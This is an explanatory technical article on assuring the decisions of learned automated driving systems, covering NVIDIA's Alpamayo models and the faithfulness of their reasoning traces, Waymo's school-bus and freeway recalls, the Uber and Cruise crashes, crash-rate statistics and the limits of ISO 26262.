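# Assuring the reasoning and intent of learned driving systems

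## How a learned system decides what a vehicle does

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a road vehicle in place of a person for all or part of a trip. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rules such a system used to choose its actions. In many newer systems, a neural network trained on recorded driving makes that choice, and some of these networks also generate a sentence giving a reason for it. This complicates assurance, the work of building well-founded confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A vehicle can follow its planned path to within a few centimeters and still be dangerous if the plan is wrong.

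How much a bad plan matters depends partly on whether a person is there to catch it. The usual scale, from the engineering standards body SAE International, has six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the sustained driving. The system handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, while a person watches the road and stays ready to step in. A Level 3 system does all the driving while it is switched on, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. Level 5 removes that restriction. An attentive driver should therefore catch a poor choice at Level 2, but a Level 4 robotaxi may have nobody at the wheel to do so.

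Safety engineers call any potential source of harm a hazard. Loss of braking is a hazard, and so is pulling out in front of a cyclist when every part of the car is working. Functional safety, the older discipline, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, so it doesn't cover the second case.

### Route, maneuver and control

Driving involves choices at three levels, which can be illustrated by a van double-parked on a two-way street. At the route level, navigation software has already chosen this street for the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose driving system is under discussion). At the maneuver level, the system chooses whether to wait behind the van or cross the center line to pass it, whether to go before or after an oncoming cyclist, and how much room to leave in case a door opens. At the control level, the system calculates, many times a second, the steering angle and the braking or motor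 force that keep the car on the chosen path.

The decision system makes the maneuver-level choices. The controller receives each choice as a trajectory, which is the vehicle's planned positions and speeds over the next few seconds. If that trajectory runs into a cyclist's path, following it accurately makes a collision more likely.

At the middle level, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) has a closed list of fifteen driving decisions, seven about speed and eight about sideways movement. Passing the van is an "out-of-lane nudge", in which the vehicle briefly and deliberately crosses the lane line to gain clearance, then returns to its original lane. The list also separates decisions that a trajectory alone may not distinguish. Slowing behind a car in the same stream of traffic counts as following, while slowing for a pedestrian counts as yielding, even though the two speed profiles could be identical.

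### Where engineers can inspect a decision

The traditional design is a modular pipeline. One component detects objects, another predicts where they will move, a third plans the trajectory and a controller follows it. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), handwritten rules and interfaces work poorly in unusual scenes, and perception errors grow as they pass down the chain. But the interfaces help investigators, because what each component passes to the next has a defined meaning, even if the component is an opaque neural network. After a bad pass around the van, an engineer can look up whether the detector registered the cyclist, what path the predictor assigned to the cyclist, and which rule or cost led the planner to rank passing above waiting.

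An end-to-end network maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or control commands. It learns to do this by imitating human drivers or by trial and error. Engineers can see the camera images and the trajectory, but there is no stage in between where they can look up the chosen maneuver. Some networks, such as UniAD, still produce detected objects and forecasts along the way, which give engineers a partial view of the intermediate steps. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) traces the difficulty of identifying the maneuver to vocabulary, because driving rules concern lanes, pedestrians and right of way, while a network's internal numbers are not labeled in those terms. A path that swings left around a van could result from a decision to pass, a decision to change lanes, or a failure to detect the lane line.

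A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds a driving output to a large model that already handles images and text. Hu and colleagues write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). Here *x* is the input, such as camera images, instructions and the vehicle's own speed; *F* is the vision-language model, or backbone; and *H* is the head that turns the backbone's internal representation into an action *a*. Many VLAs also produce a reasoning trace before or with the trajectory. The trace is a statement in ordinary words of what the vehicle will do and why, which engineers can inspect.

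How useful a driving model's written reasoning is depends on how that reasoning connects to the planned trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares several arrangements. In AutoVLA, reasoning text and action codes form one continuous sequence, so the model generates each waypoint with the text directly in its context. ORION's planner receives a planning token, a list of numbers that the language model computes, instead of the written text. In dual-system designs such as DriveVLM, the language model supplies guidance and a separate planner computes the trajectory. An engineer can read the guidance as it passes from one to the other.

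### Alpamayo, step by step

Much of the published testing of driving VLAs uses Alpamayo, a family of open models from NVIDIA. Versions 1 and 1.5 share one layout.

The model receives little input. According to the version 1 model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), it takes four frames from each of four cameras (front wide-angle, front telephoto, and one facing each side), covering 0.4 seconds. It also takes sixteen past positions of its own vehicle, recorded at tenth-of-a-second intervals, and a text prompt. It has no lidar or radar input. The model must judge whether a van is parked or merely stopped in traffic from how the van looks, because 0.4 seconds is too short to show how long it has stood there. Hazard lights flash once or twice a second, so all the frames can fall between flashes.

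The 8.2-billion-parameter backbone converts this input into tokens and then generates its reasoning trace one token at a time. NVIDIA calls the trace's format a chain of causation. It gives a driving decision and the observed causes that motivate it, usually in a single sentence. Manalu and colleagues give an example that would almost suit the van: "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." However, traces that state an out-of-lane nudge seem to be rare. Yu and colleagues found none among 150 outputs of version 1.5, although they had tried to sample every type of decision.

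Annotators who wrote training traces could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, a rule meant to keep future events out of the explanation. The released model receives images from only the last 0.4 seconds, so some of the evidence behind a training trace may be missing from the model's input.

As the backbone processes and generates tokens, each of its layers stores a numerical record of every token so far, called the key-value cache. This cache covers the images, ego history, prompt and trace. A second network of 2.3 billion parameters, the action expert, then produces the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer of the action expert reads the full cache of the matching backbone layer.

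The action expert starts from random noise in the shape of 64 pairs of numbers, each pair standing for an acceleration and a curvature. In training, it receives a mixture of noise *ε* and the control sequence *u* from a recorded drive,

*u*ₜ = *t*·*u* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*,

where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure driving), and it learns to predict *u* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the driving. In use there is no recorded drive to copy. The action expert predicts a direction, moves the numbers a small step that way and repeats, ten times by default. Different starting noise can end in a different path, so one scene and one trace can yield several trajectories.

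Simple arithmetic turns the accelerations and curvatures into a path. Each acceleration changes the speed for the next tenth of a second, and each curvature, multiplied by speed, gives the rate at which the heading changes. At 10 meters per second, a curvature of 0.01 per meter turns the car by about 0.6 degrees per step. Sixty-four steps give a trajectory of 6.4 seconds, which the paper rounds to 6. Building the path this way keeps it close to what a real car can drive, but has no bearing on whether the car should drive it.

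In NVIDIA's timing test, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write a 40-token trace, while a version without the trace took 29. Despite the time spent on the trace, the model's architecture does not force the path to follow it. The action expert can use the same visual features that the backbone used to write the trace, and could derive the swerve around the van from those features alone.

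Kim and colleagues used 100 clips and version 1.5 to estimate how much the training error would grow if they removed each unit of the backbone. In the late layers, writing the trace depended mostly on text tokens, whereas predicting the path also depended on vision and ego history. This evidence is indirect because it shows where the information comes from, but not whether a different sentence in the trace would have produced a different path. Experiments that change the sentence have so far produced conflicting results. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a strong effect for version 1.5 in a simulator, while Manalu and colleagues report a weak one on recorded scenes.

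### Which Alpamayo?

Papers disagree about how NVIDIA trained the model they call Alpamayo-R1. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for sound reasoning, for agreement between its reasoning trace and its trajectory, and for safe and smooth motion. Rewarding the reasoning alone improved the reasoning score but lowered the agreement score from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85.

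NVIDIA got those results with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. The R1 weights that researchers can download have about 10 billion, and NVIDIA states in the code repository for that release, *Alpamayo 1*, that they have had no reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues are therefore right that the R1 they tested had only supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation of labeled examples. Yu and colleagues describe R1 as a product of reinforcement learning, which is true of the model in the R1 paper but not of the downloadable weights.

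Version 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, but comparing it with the earlier version cannot isolate the effect of that stage because other things changed too. Manalu and colleagues state that the models "differ only in post-training", but NVIDIA's documents contradict this. The newer model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists a new backbone, public driving datasets in the training mix and far more reasoning traces. The launch announcement, NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), also lists new navigation commands such as "turn left in 200m". The newer card's reported improvements of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in agreement don't isolate the effect either, because they repeat the small model's results from 2025, next to a leftover drafting note about updating them for the 10-billion-parameter model.

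| | Alpamayo 1 (formerly R1) | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights released | December 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Parameters | about 10 billion | about 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Backbone | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner |
| Reinforcement learning | no | yes | yes |
| Navigation commands | no | yes | yes |
| Reasoning traces in training | 700,000 (model card) | 3 million | about 3.7 million |

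The count for version 1 is uncertain because an August overview, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), gives 3 million for both older versions. NVIDIA offers the newest model for labeling data as well as for planning. This model outputs its maneuver ("yield", "stop", "change lanes") separately from the trace, so engineers have one more output to compare with the path.

NVIDIA presents all three as "teachers" that run in data centers. Developers train smaller student models to imitate them, and the students run in cars. NVIDIA estimates that the first students will be in production vehicles around late 2026 or early 2027. A finding about Alpamayo may not hold for a student, so the student would need separate testing.

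### Three uses of "intent"

Writers on automated driving use "intent" for what the ego vehicle is pursuing, for what the system predicts other road users will do, and for what the vehicle declares it will do. On the street with the van, the ego vehicle's intent is to pass and return to its lane. The cyclist also has an intent, perhaps to keep coming, which the system has to estimate. The vehicle declares its own intent to engineers or passengers through a reasoning trace, and to people outside through its turn signal, speed and position. Here, "intent" without a qualifier means what the ego vehicle is pursuing.

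A learned system's reasoning trace may describe waiting while its planned trajectory edges out around a van. The trace and trajectory may also agree but both depend on a wrong prediction about a cyclist. The ego vehicle's own intent is harder to determine than its reasoning or its predictions about other road users, because there may be no variable that holds it. Engineers must then infer it from the trajectory or accept the intent stated in the trace without verification.

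### Where decision failures arise

A decision failure is an unsafe or unlawful choice made while hardware and software run as designed. It can start with a misread scene. Yu and colleagues show a trace in which the system keeps its distance from a lead vehicle it describes as "directly ahead in our lane" when that vehicle is in the next lane. The system may also detect a road user correctly but misjudge what they will do, such as expecting the cyclist to stop. Sometimes neither the programming nor the training data covers the situation, such as a police officer waving traffic past the van against a red light.

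A system may also show bad judgment, choosing badly even when it has all the facts. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the plan in the trace is to nudge left to overtake while an oncoming car is in the opposing lane. They also describe reasoning that begins with a plan to yield to a merging vehicle and ends with a decision to change into that vehicle's lane.

VLAs can also fail by planning a path that doesn't match their stated decision. *Alpamayo-R1* includes a case from before reinforcement learning in which the trace correctly calls for stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the trajectory stops halfway and never resumes. Engineers use the term "consistency" to mean that the trajectory carries out the maneuver stated in the trace.

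Several of these failures look the same from outside. A car that pulls out into the cyclist's path may have failed to detect the cyclist, misjudged what the cyclist would do, or accepted too small a gap, and each calls for a different fix. Engineers can usually tell these failures apart from a modular pipeline's logs, but not from an end-to-end network's trajectory. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo's traces as a way to diagnose whether perception, reasoning or action generation went wrong. A trace that omits the cyclist suggests that the system misread the scene, but this isn't conclusive, because the action expert also had the images and may have responded to something the trace left out. The diagnosis therefore depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the trajectory.

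## Wrong decisions by vehicles in working order

The best-documented decision failures on public roads come from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs Level 4 driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Waymo must file explanations of safety defects with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Those filings give the company's own account of what went wrong but leave out much about how the software works.

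### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it retracts its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus but did not wait. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it, and drove the length of its left side. On the way, it passed close to children getting off and then passed the extended stop arm.

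Waymo told Reuters the next month that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached. That could explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car then continued past the stop arm.

NHTSA learned of the incident from a television report and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, was using cameras on its buses to count such incidents. In an email to Waymo on November 24, NHTSA cited 19 documented violations there and asked whether the company would stop running its cars while children traveled to and from school, as the district wanted (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one of the 19, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing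 the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo declined to suspend service, saying its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Waymo gave its explanation on December 10 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then "reasoned that it should proceed". This feature had existed for some time before the problem began with a software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted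 other road users' intentions.

On this account, the car had detected the bus and was already yielding to it. The software then wrongly predicted what another vehicle was about to do, and prioritized moving out of the way over staying put. Waymo reported no malfunction and wrote that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions remained fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. The remedy changed the software's priorities so that a car no longer moves out of the way when it should be waiting for a bus with its lights flashing.

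The filing doesn't show whether a learned component was responsible. "Reasoned" is Waymo's description and isn't evidence that the software wrote a reasoning trace. Waymo's researchers have published neural networks that predict other road users' motion, such as Wayformer, so the changed prediction method may well have been learned. The priority-vehicle feature could be a handwritten rule, a penalty that the planner weighs, or something the system learned in training. A learned prediction may have triggered a handwritten rule, in which case neither would have caused the violations alone.

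NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, asked for records that could separate these possibilities. It requested video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the paths it predicted for other road users. It also asked whether any system was in a degraded state, and for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each possible violation. An investigator could compare the predictions with the plans to check whether the software predicted that the bus would pull away, or predicted that it would stay and the car moved anyway.

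### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the fix across its fleet between November 5 and November 17, 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the behavior, the last from November 14, and of no collisions. By late January 2026, the Austin district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). The Atlanta count begins three months before the August release, so the behavior in the recall report cannot have caused any of the nine that happened before the release.

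The same violation occurred in a different way in Austin on January 12, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car without driving it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

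Here the car's first choice was right, and the software was uncertain enough to trigger a request for help. A remote staff member then gave wrong information, and the system acted on it. The November fix concerned the priority given to moving out of another vehicle's way, so it might not have prevented this. An assurance argument for the decision system therefore also has to cover remote staff, what they can see, and what the car does with a mistaken answer.

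On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to review whether the remedy was adequate. In the opening notice, NHTSA states that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the November 17 remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to the same post.

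The notice shows that violations continued after the fix, but not whether the fix made them less frequent. Less than three months passed between the August release and the end of the rollout, and nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query, while the fleet kept growing. Most of the incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if each car had become much less likely to pass a bus. To measure the change, NHTSA would need the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the fix, which it asked Waymo for in December 2025. Waymo's reply is also limited, because a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation.

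### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar course in 2026, with a recall, a fix and then more incidents. The first filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area of active construction.

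The Phoenix events began with a misread scene. For the Bay Area events, Waymo said that the software failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might have detected the cones correctly and driven between them to avoid another hazard. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, ranked these zones above other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when the software detected that it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25 and finished installing the remedy on June 29.

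Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from later recall documents that eight more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None involved a collision. A day after three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, another Waymo met a traffic break, in which police cars slow all lanes by driving across them. It moved onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked that too. (Accounts of the dates differ. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts the Burlingame entry on November 5.)

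The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways effective November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones after earlier corrective action, and it will keep the restriction until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It said it was working with the state to resume service and had restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated performance, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

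Later that month Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed that recall, 26E086, so it was keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall was for a problem where cars stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped. Waymo had fixed that problem before filing. Public accounts don't establish whether the software misread the officer's gestures or read them correctly but gave priority to something else, such as a green light. They also don't identify a malfunction or a learned component as the cause in either recall.

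A May 2026 recall is a clearer example of a vehicle detecting a hazard but responding inadequately. On higher-speed roads, a Waymo vehicle could "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A decision failure can combine with other causes, as it did in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her past positions each time, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. This was a perception and prediction failure. The decision failure came 1.2 seconds before impact, when the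 software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had designed in this delay to keep the car from reacting to false alarms.

The car's safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its self-driving system was in control. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The braking could come too late without any malfunction, and the one-second delay was a deliberate design choice.

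In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but struck her, trapping her underneath, then pulled over toward the curb and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the car pulled over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, not because a part was broken. Pulling over can be reasonable after a minor side impact, but it was dangerous with a person under the car, and the software had lost track of her. The published account does not establish whether a learned component selected the maneuver.

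Cruise's managers made the consequences worse by failing to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. The company lost its California permits for commercial deployment and driverless testing, according to a paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Better perception might have prevented the dragging, but not the organizational failure.

### What the crash record can show

Waymo often responds to criticism of particular incidents by citing its overall safety record. When it announced the school-bus recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Its latest figure, from September 2026, is 95% fewer serious crashes. Rivers repeats this figure without giving the method behind it.

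Waymo's researchers set out a method in an earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They divided the number of Waymo crashes of each severity by the miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel, then compared the result with a human rate based on police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the same areas. Because Waymo's cars concentrate in certain parts of each city, the researchers adjusted the human rate to match. They found 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, the same ratio as "twelve times fewer".

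For people choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver, injury rates are more informative than a handful of violations. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In the Austin incident of January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus. If human drivers replaced Waymos, a regulator that took Waymos off the road for passing school buses might cause more injuries than it prevented.

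But the study only partly addresses the problems behind the recalls. It covers surface streets, so it has no bearing on freeway construction zones. It also averages over every kind of situation, and a system that is much safer than people at ordinary intersections can still have a fault in how it responds to stopped buses.

For rare outcomes there is also the problem of mileage. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

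*P*(0) = e^(−*rn*).

At 95% confidence, the largest rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = 2.996, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, applied this to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet has a lower death rate, its operator would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)).

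One death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At its rate then of two million miles a week, it would reach 275 million around March 2027, or sooner given its growth. However, its record already includes a death if crashes count regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

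The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is hard to defend when the software keeps changing. Waymo's first 100 million miles all came before the August 2025 release that set off the school-bus violations, so they provide no evidence about its effects. The fleet then drove roughly 18 million miles between the broad deployment of that release and the completion of the fix, and the behavior caused no collisions. By the same formula, that record does not rule out a true rate of one such collision per 6 million miles, or about one every three weeks for a fleet of that size.

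Crash rates do not include violations that cause no collision. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed a mandatory crash report five days later. The Atlanta bus incident produced no crash report. NHTSA's summary table for that investigation lists zero crashes and one "other" report, from the media. Under Kusano and colleagues' method, the trip past the bus would add miles but no crash, which would very slightly improve Waymo's rate.

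A car that wrongly passes a stopped bus may still brake for a child in view, so Waymo's point that its sensors still worked is relevant. But a bus can hide a child until the last moment, which is one reason the law requires drivers to stop before they see anyone. In Santa Monica, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. A more useful measure for this decision would be violations per stopped bus encountered, recorded separately for each software release.

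## Why functional safety standards miss wrong decisions

A car that wrongly drives past a stopped school bus can steer and brake exactly as its engineers intended. Its developer may still have a valid proof that the controller keeps the car on its planned path and a valid record of compliance with ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, but neither covers the decision to pass the bus.

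### What a stability proof covers

The controller tracks a reference path, which is the trajectory that the decision system sends it. The tracking error is the car's actual state minus its reference state, *e* = *x* − *x*ᵣ, where the state includes position, heading and speed.

To show that this error shrinks, engineers often use a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They pick a quantity *V* that is zero when the error is zero and positive otherwise, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. Then they show that the controller makes *V* fall whenever there is any error. For sideways error alone, *V* = *e*² is enough. If *V* always falls at a rate of at least 2*kV*, for some positive constant *k*, then

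|*e*(*t*)| ≤ |*e*(0)| · exp(−*kt*).

Suppose a school bus has stopped with its stop arm out, and the decision system plans a path that swings left and passes the bus at 30 km/h. The car starts half a meter off this path, and *k* is 1 per second. After 1.6 seconds, the error is at most about 10 centimeters. Wind and bumps keep disturbing a real car, so engineers usually prove that the error ends up within a small band instead of reaching zero. If that band extends 10 centimeters to each side of the planned path, the car will pass the stop arm within 10 centimeters of that path.

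The reference path enters this proof only through *e*. If the decision system had planned a stop behind the bus, the same argument would show that the car stops there just as accurately. The proof requires that the car can drive the path, for example that the path never bends more sharply than the car can turn, but its equations don't include the children, the stop arm or the law.

Control engineers know this and normally leave the choice of path to others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, divides driving into sensing, planning and acting. It sets acting aside because control theory already covers most of it.

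### How engineers rate a fault under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) quotes the standard's definition of malfunctioning behavior as a failure or unintended behavior "with respect to the design intent". Under this definition, a brake controller malfunctions if it builds up pressure when nothing has requested it, but not if it brakes in response to a bad request.

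Engineers begin by describing the system's functions and listing the ways each could malfunction. They then pair each resulting hazard with driving situations. A hazard in a particular situation is a hazardous event, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains, and engineers rate each event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, or how common the situation is, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
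- Controllability, or how easily the people involved could avoid the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A lookup table turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Schildbach's shortcut is to add the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means ordinary quality management is enough.

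Suppose an electronic fault brakes a car hard at 110 km/h in heavy traffic. Another vehicle could hit it from behind at high speed, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time in traffic like this, so the exposure is E4. The driver can't release brakes that the electronics are applying, and the driver behind may have no time to react, so the controllability is C3. The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

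At 30 km/h, the same fault might cause only light injuries (S1), and the driver behind could normally stop in time (C2). With exposure still at E4, the total is 7, or ASIL A. But engineers must keep the worst rating for each hazard, so unintended braking stays at ASIL D. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for NHTSA that used 201 driving situations, also rated this hazard ASIL D.

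The ASIL determines how rigorous the engineering has to be. Becker and colleagues set eight safety goals, one of which was to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions, and derived 198 functional safety requirements for the braking system. Typical measures include a second processor that checks the main one, redundant sensor readings, checks for corrupted messages, and a switch to a safe state before a fault can do harm. The target for random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal is at most 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and at most 100 at B and C.

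Software needs different measures from hardware because it doesn't wear out. Its errors usually come from wrong requirements or coding mistakes, so engineers rely mainly on a disciplined development process. Redundancy protects software less than hardware. Schildbach cites research in which separate teams writing the same program were likely to make the same errors.

None of this measures the level of risk. According to *Risk Management Core*, ISO 26262 has no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Becker and colleagues write that the industry treats the remaining risk as acceptable once developers have followed the standard's recommendations.

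### Rating a decision to proceed

Now suppose that the brakes, steering and computers all work, but the decision system chooses to drive past the stopped bus. An analyst could add "passes a stopped school bus" to the list of malfunctions, since nobody wanted the car to do that. The next task is to find what could cause it, but the usual candidates (short circuits, broken connections and corrupted memory) are all absent in this case.

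The NHTSA braking study left the decision to brake out of its analysis. When another system, such as adaptive cruise control, requests braking while the driver's foot is off the pedal, the study classed carrying out the request as "not hazardous" and failing to carry it out as a hazard. It examined faults in transmitting the request, but not errors within the system that made it. It also assumed a competent driver and did not analyze why the driver might decide to brake.

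Those were sensible limits for a study of brakes. But if engineers analyze brakes and steering this way, they will treat the command from a wrong decision as valid. Somebody has to analyze the decision system separately, and must again decide what counts as a malfunction.

Severity is easy to rate as S3, because a car that passes a stopped bus could kill a child. Exposure is harder to apply. Becker and colleagues quote the standard's definition of exposure as being in a situation that can be hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode". The scale therefore rates rarer situations lower, because a fault has to occur while the car is in one. Stopped school buses are fairly rare, so an analyst might choose E2. With C3 for controllability, the total is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B, two levels below the rating for unintended braking.

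That credit is misleading for a decision failure, because the situation triggers the failure. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 50 hours of driving, for 30 seconds each time, or one six-thousandth of its driving time. A random hardware fault at the ASIL B limit occurs once in 10 million hours, so it would coincide with a stopped bus about once in 60 billion hours. Software that always misjudges stopped buses, however, would fail once in 50 hours.

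The decision system also influences how often the car encounters a given situation. A car that readily crosses the center line will meet more oncoming traffic than one that waits. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes an earlier method that multiplied severity, exposure and controllability, because exposure depends on the driving system. Analysts can reduce the problem by describing only the ego vehicle's surroundings in each scenario and leaving out its actions, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends. They would still have to estimate how often a particular system ends up in those surroundings.

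Suppose the analysts assign ASIL D despite the arithmetic. The hardware would then fail less often, but a hardware failure didn't cause this decision. A second processor running the same network on the same images would normally reach the same decision, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. Message checks would confirm that the plan to pass the bus had arrived intact. The rules for software development could help more, because they include writing requirements and testing against them, but only if somebody has written a requirement that the decision violates.

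### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 grew out of work on systems such as airbags and stability control, in cars that people drive. Its risk model is built on the idea that a driver is part of the control of the vehicle, according to the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020). A driver who notices the car doing something odd can brake, steer or switch the feature off. The driver also decides where the car should go. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) calls the transfer of such decisions to a machine the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems.

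Controllability still has meaning without a driver, because the wording that Becker and colleagues quote refers to "the persons involved", which includes people near the vehicle. A pedestrian who jumps clear would count. But a child crossing in front of a school bus can't be relied on to get out of the way, and Schildbach expects engineers to rate most hazards C3 from Level 3 upward.

Removing the driver makes the standard stricter. With a driver, a fault that rates S3, E4 and C1 totals 8, or ASIL B. Without one, C1 becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the level becomes D. The allowed rate of dangerous hardware failures drops from 100 per billion hours to 10. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that the stricter level also applies to parts that an automated vehicle inherits from an ordinary car, so engineers have to analyze those parts again.

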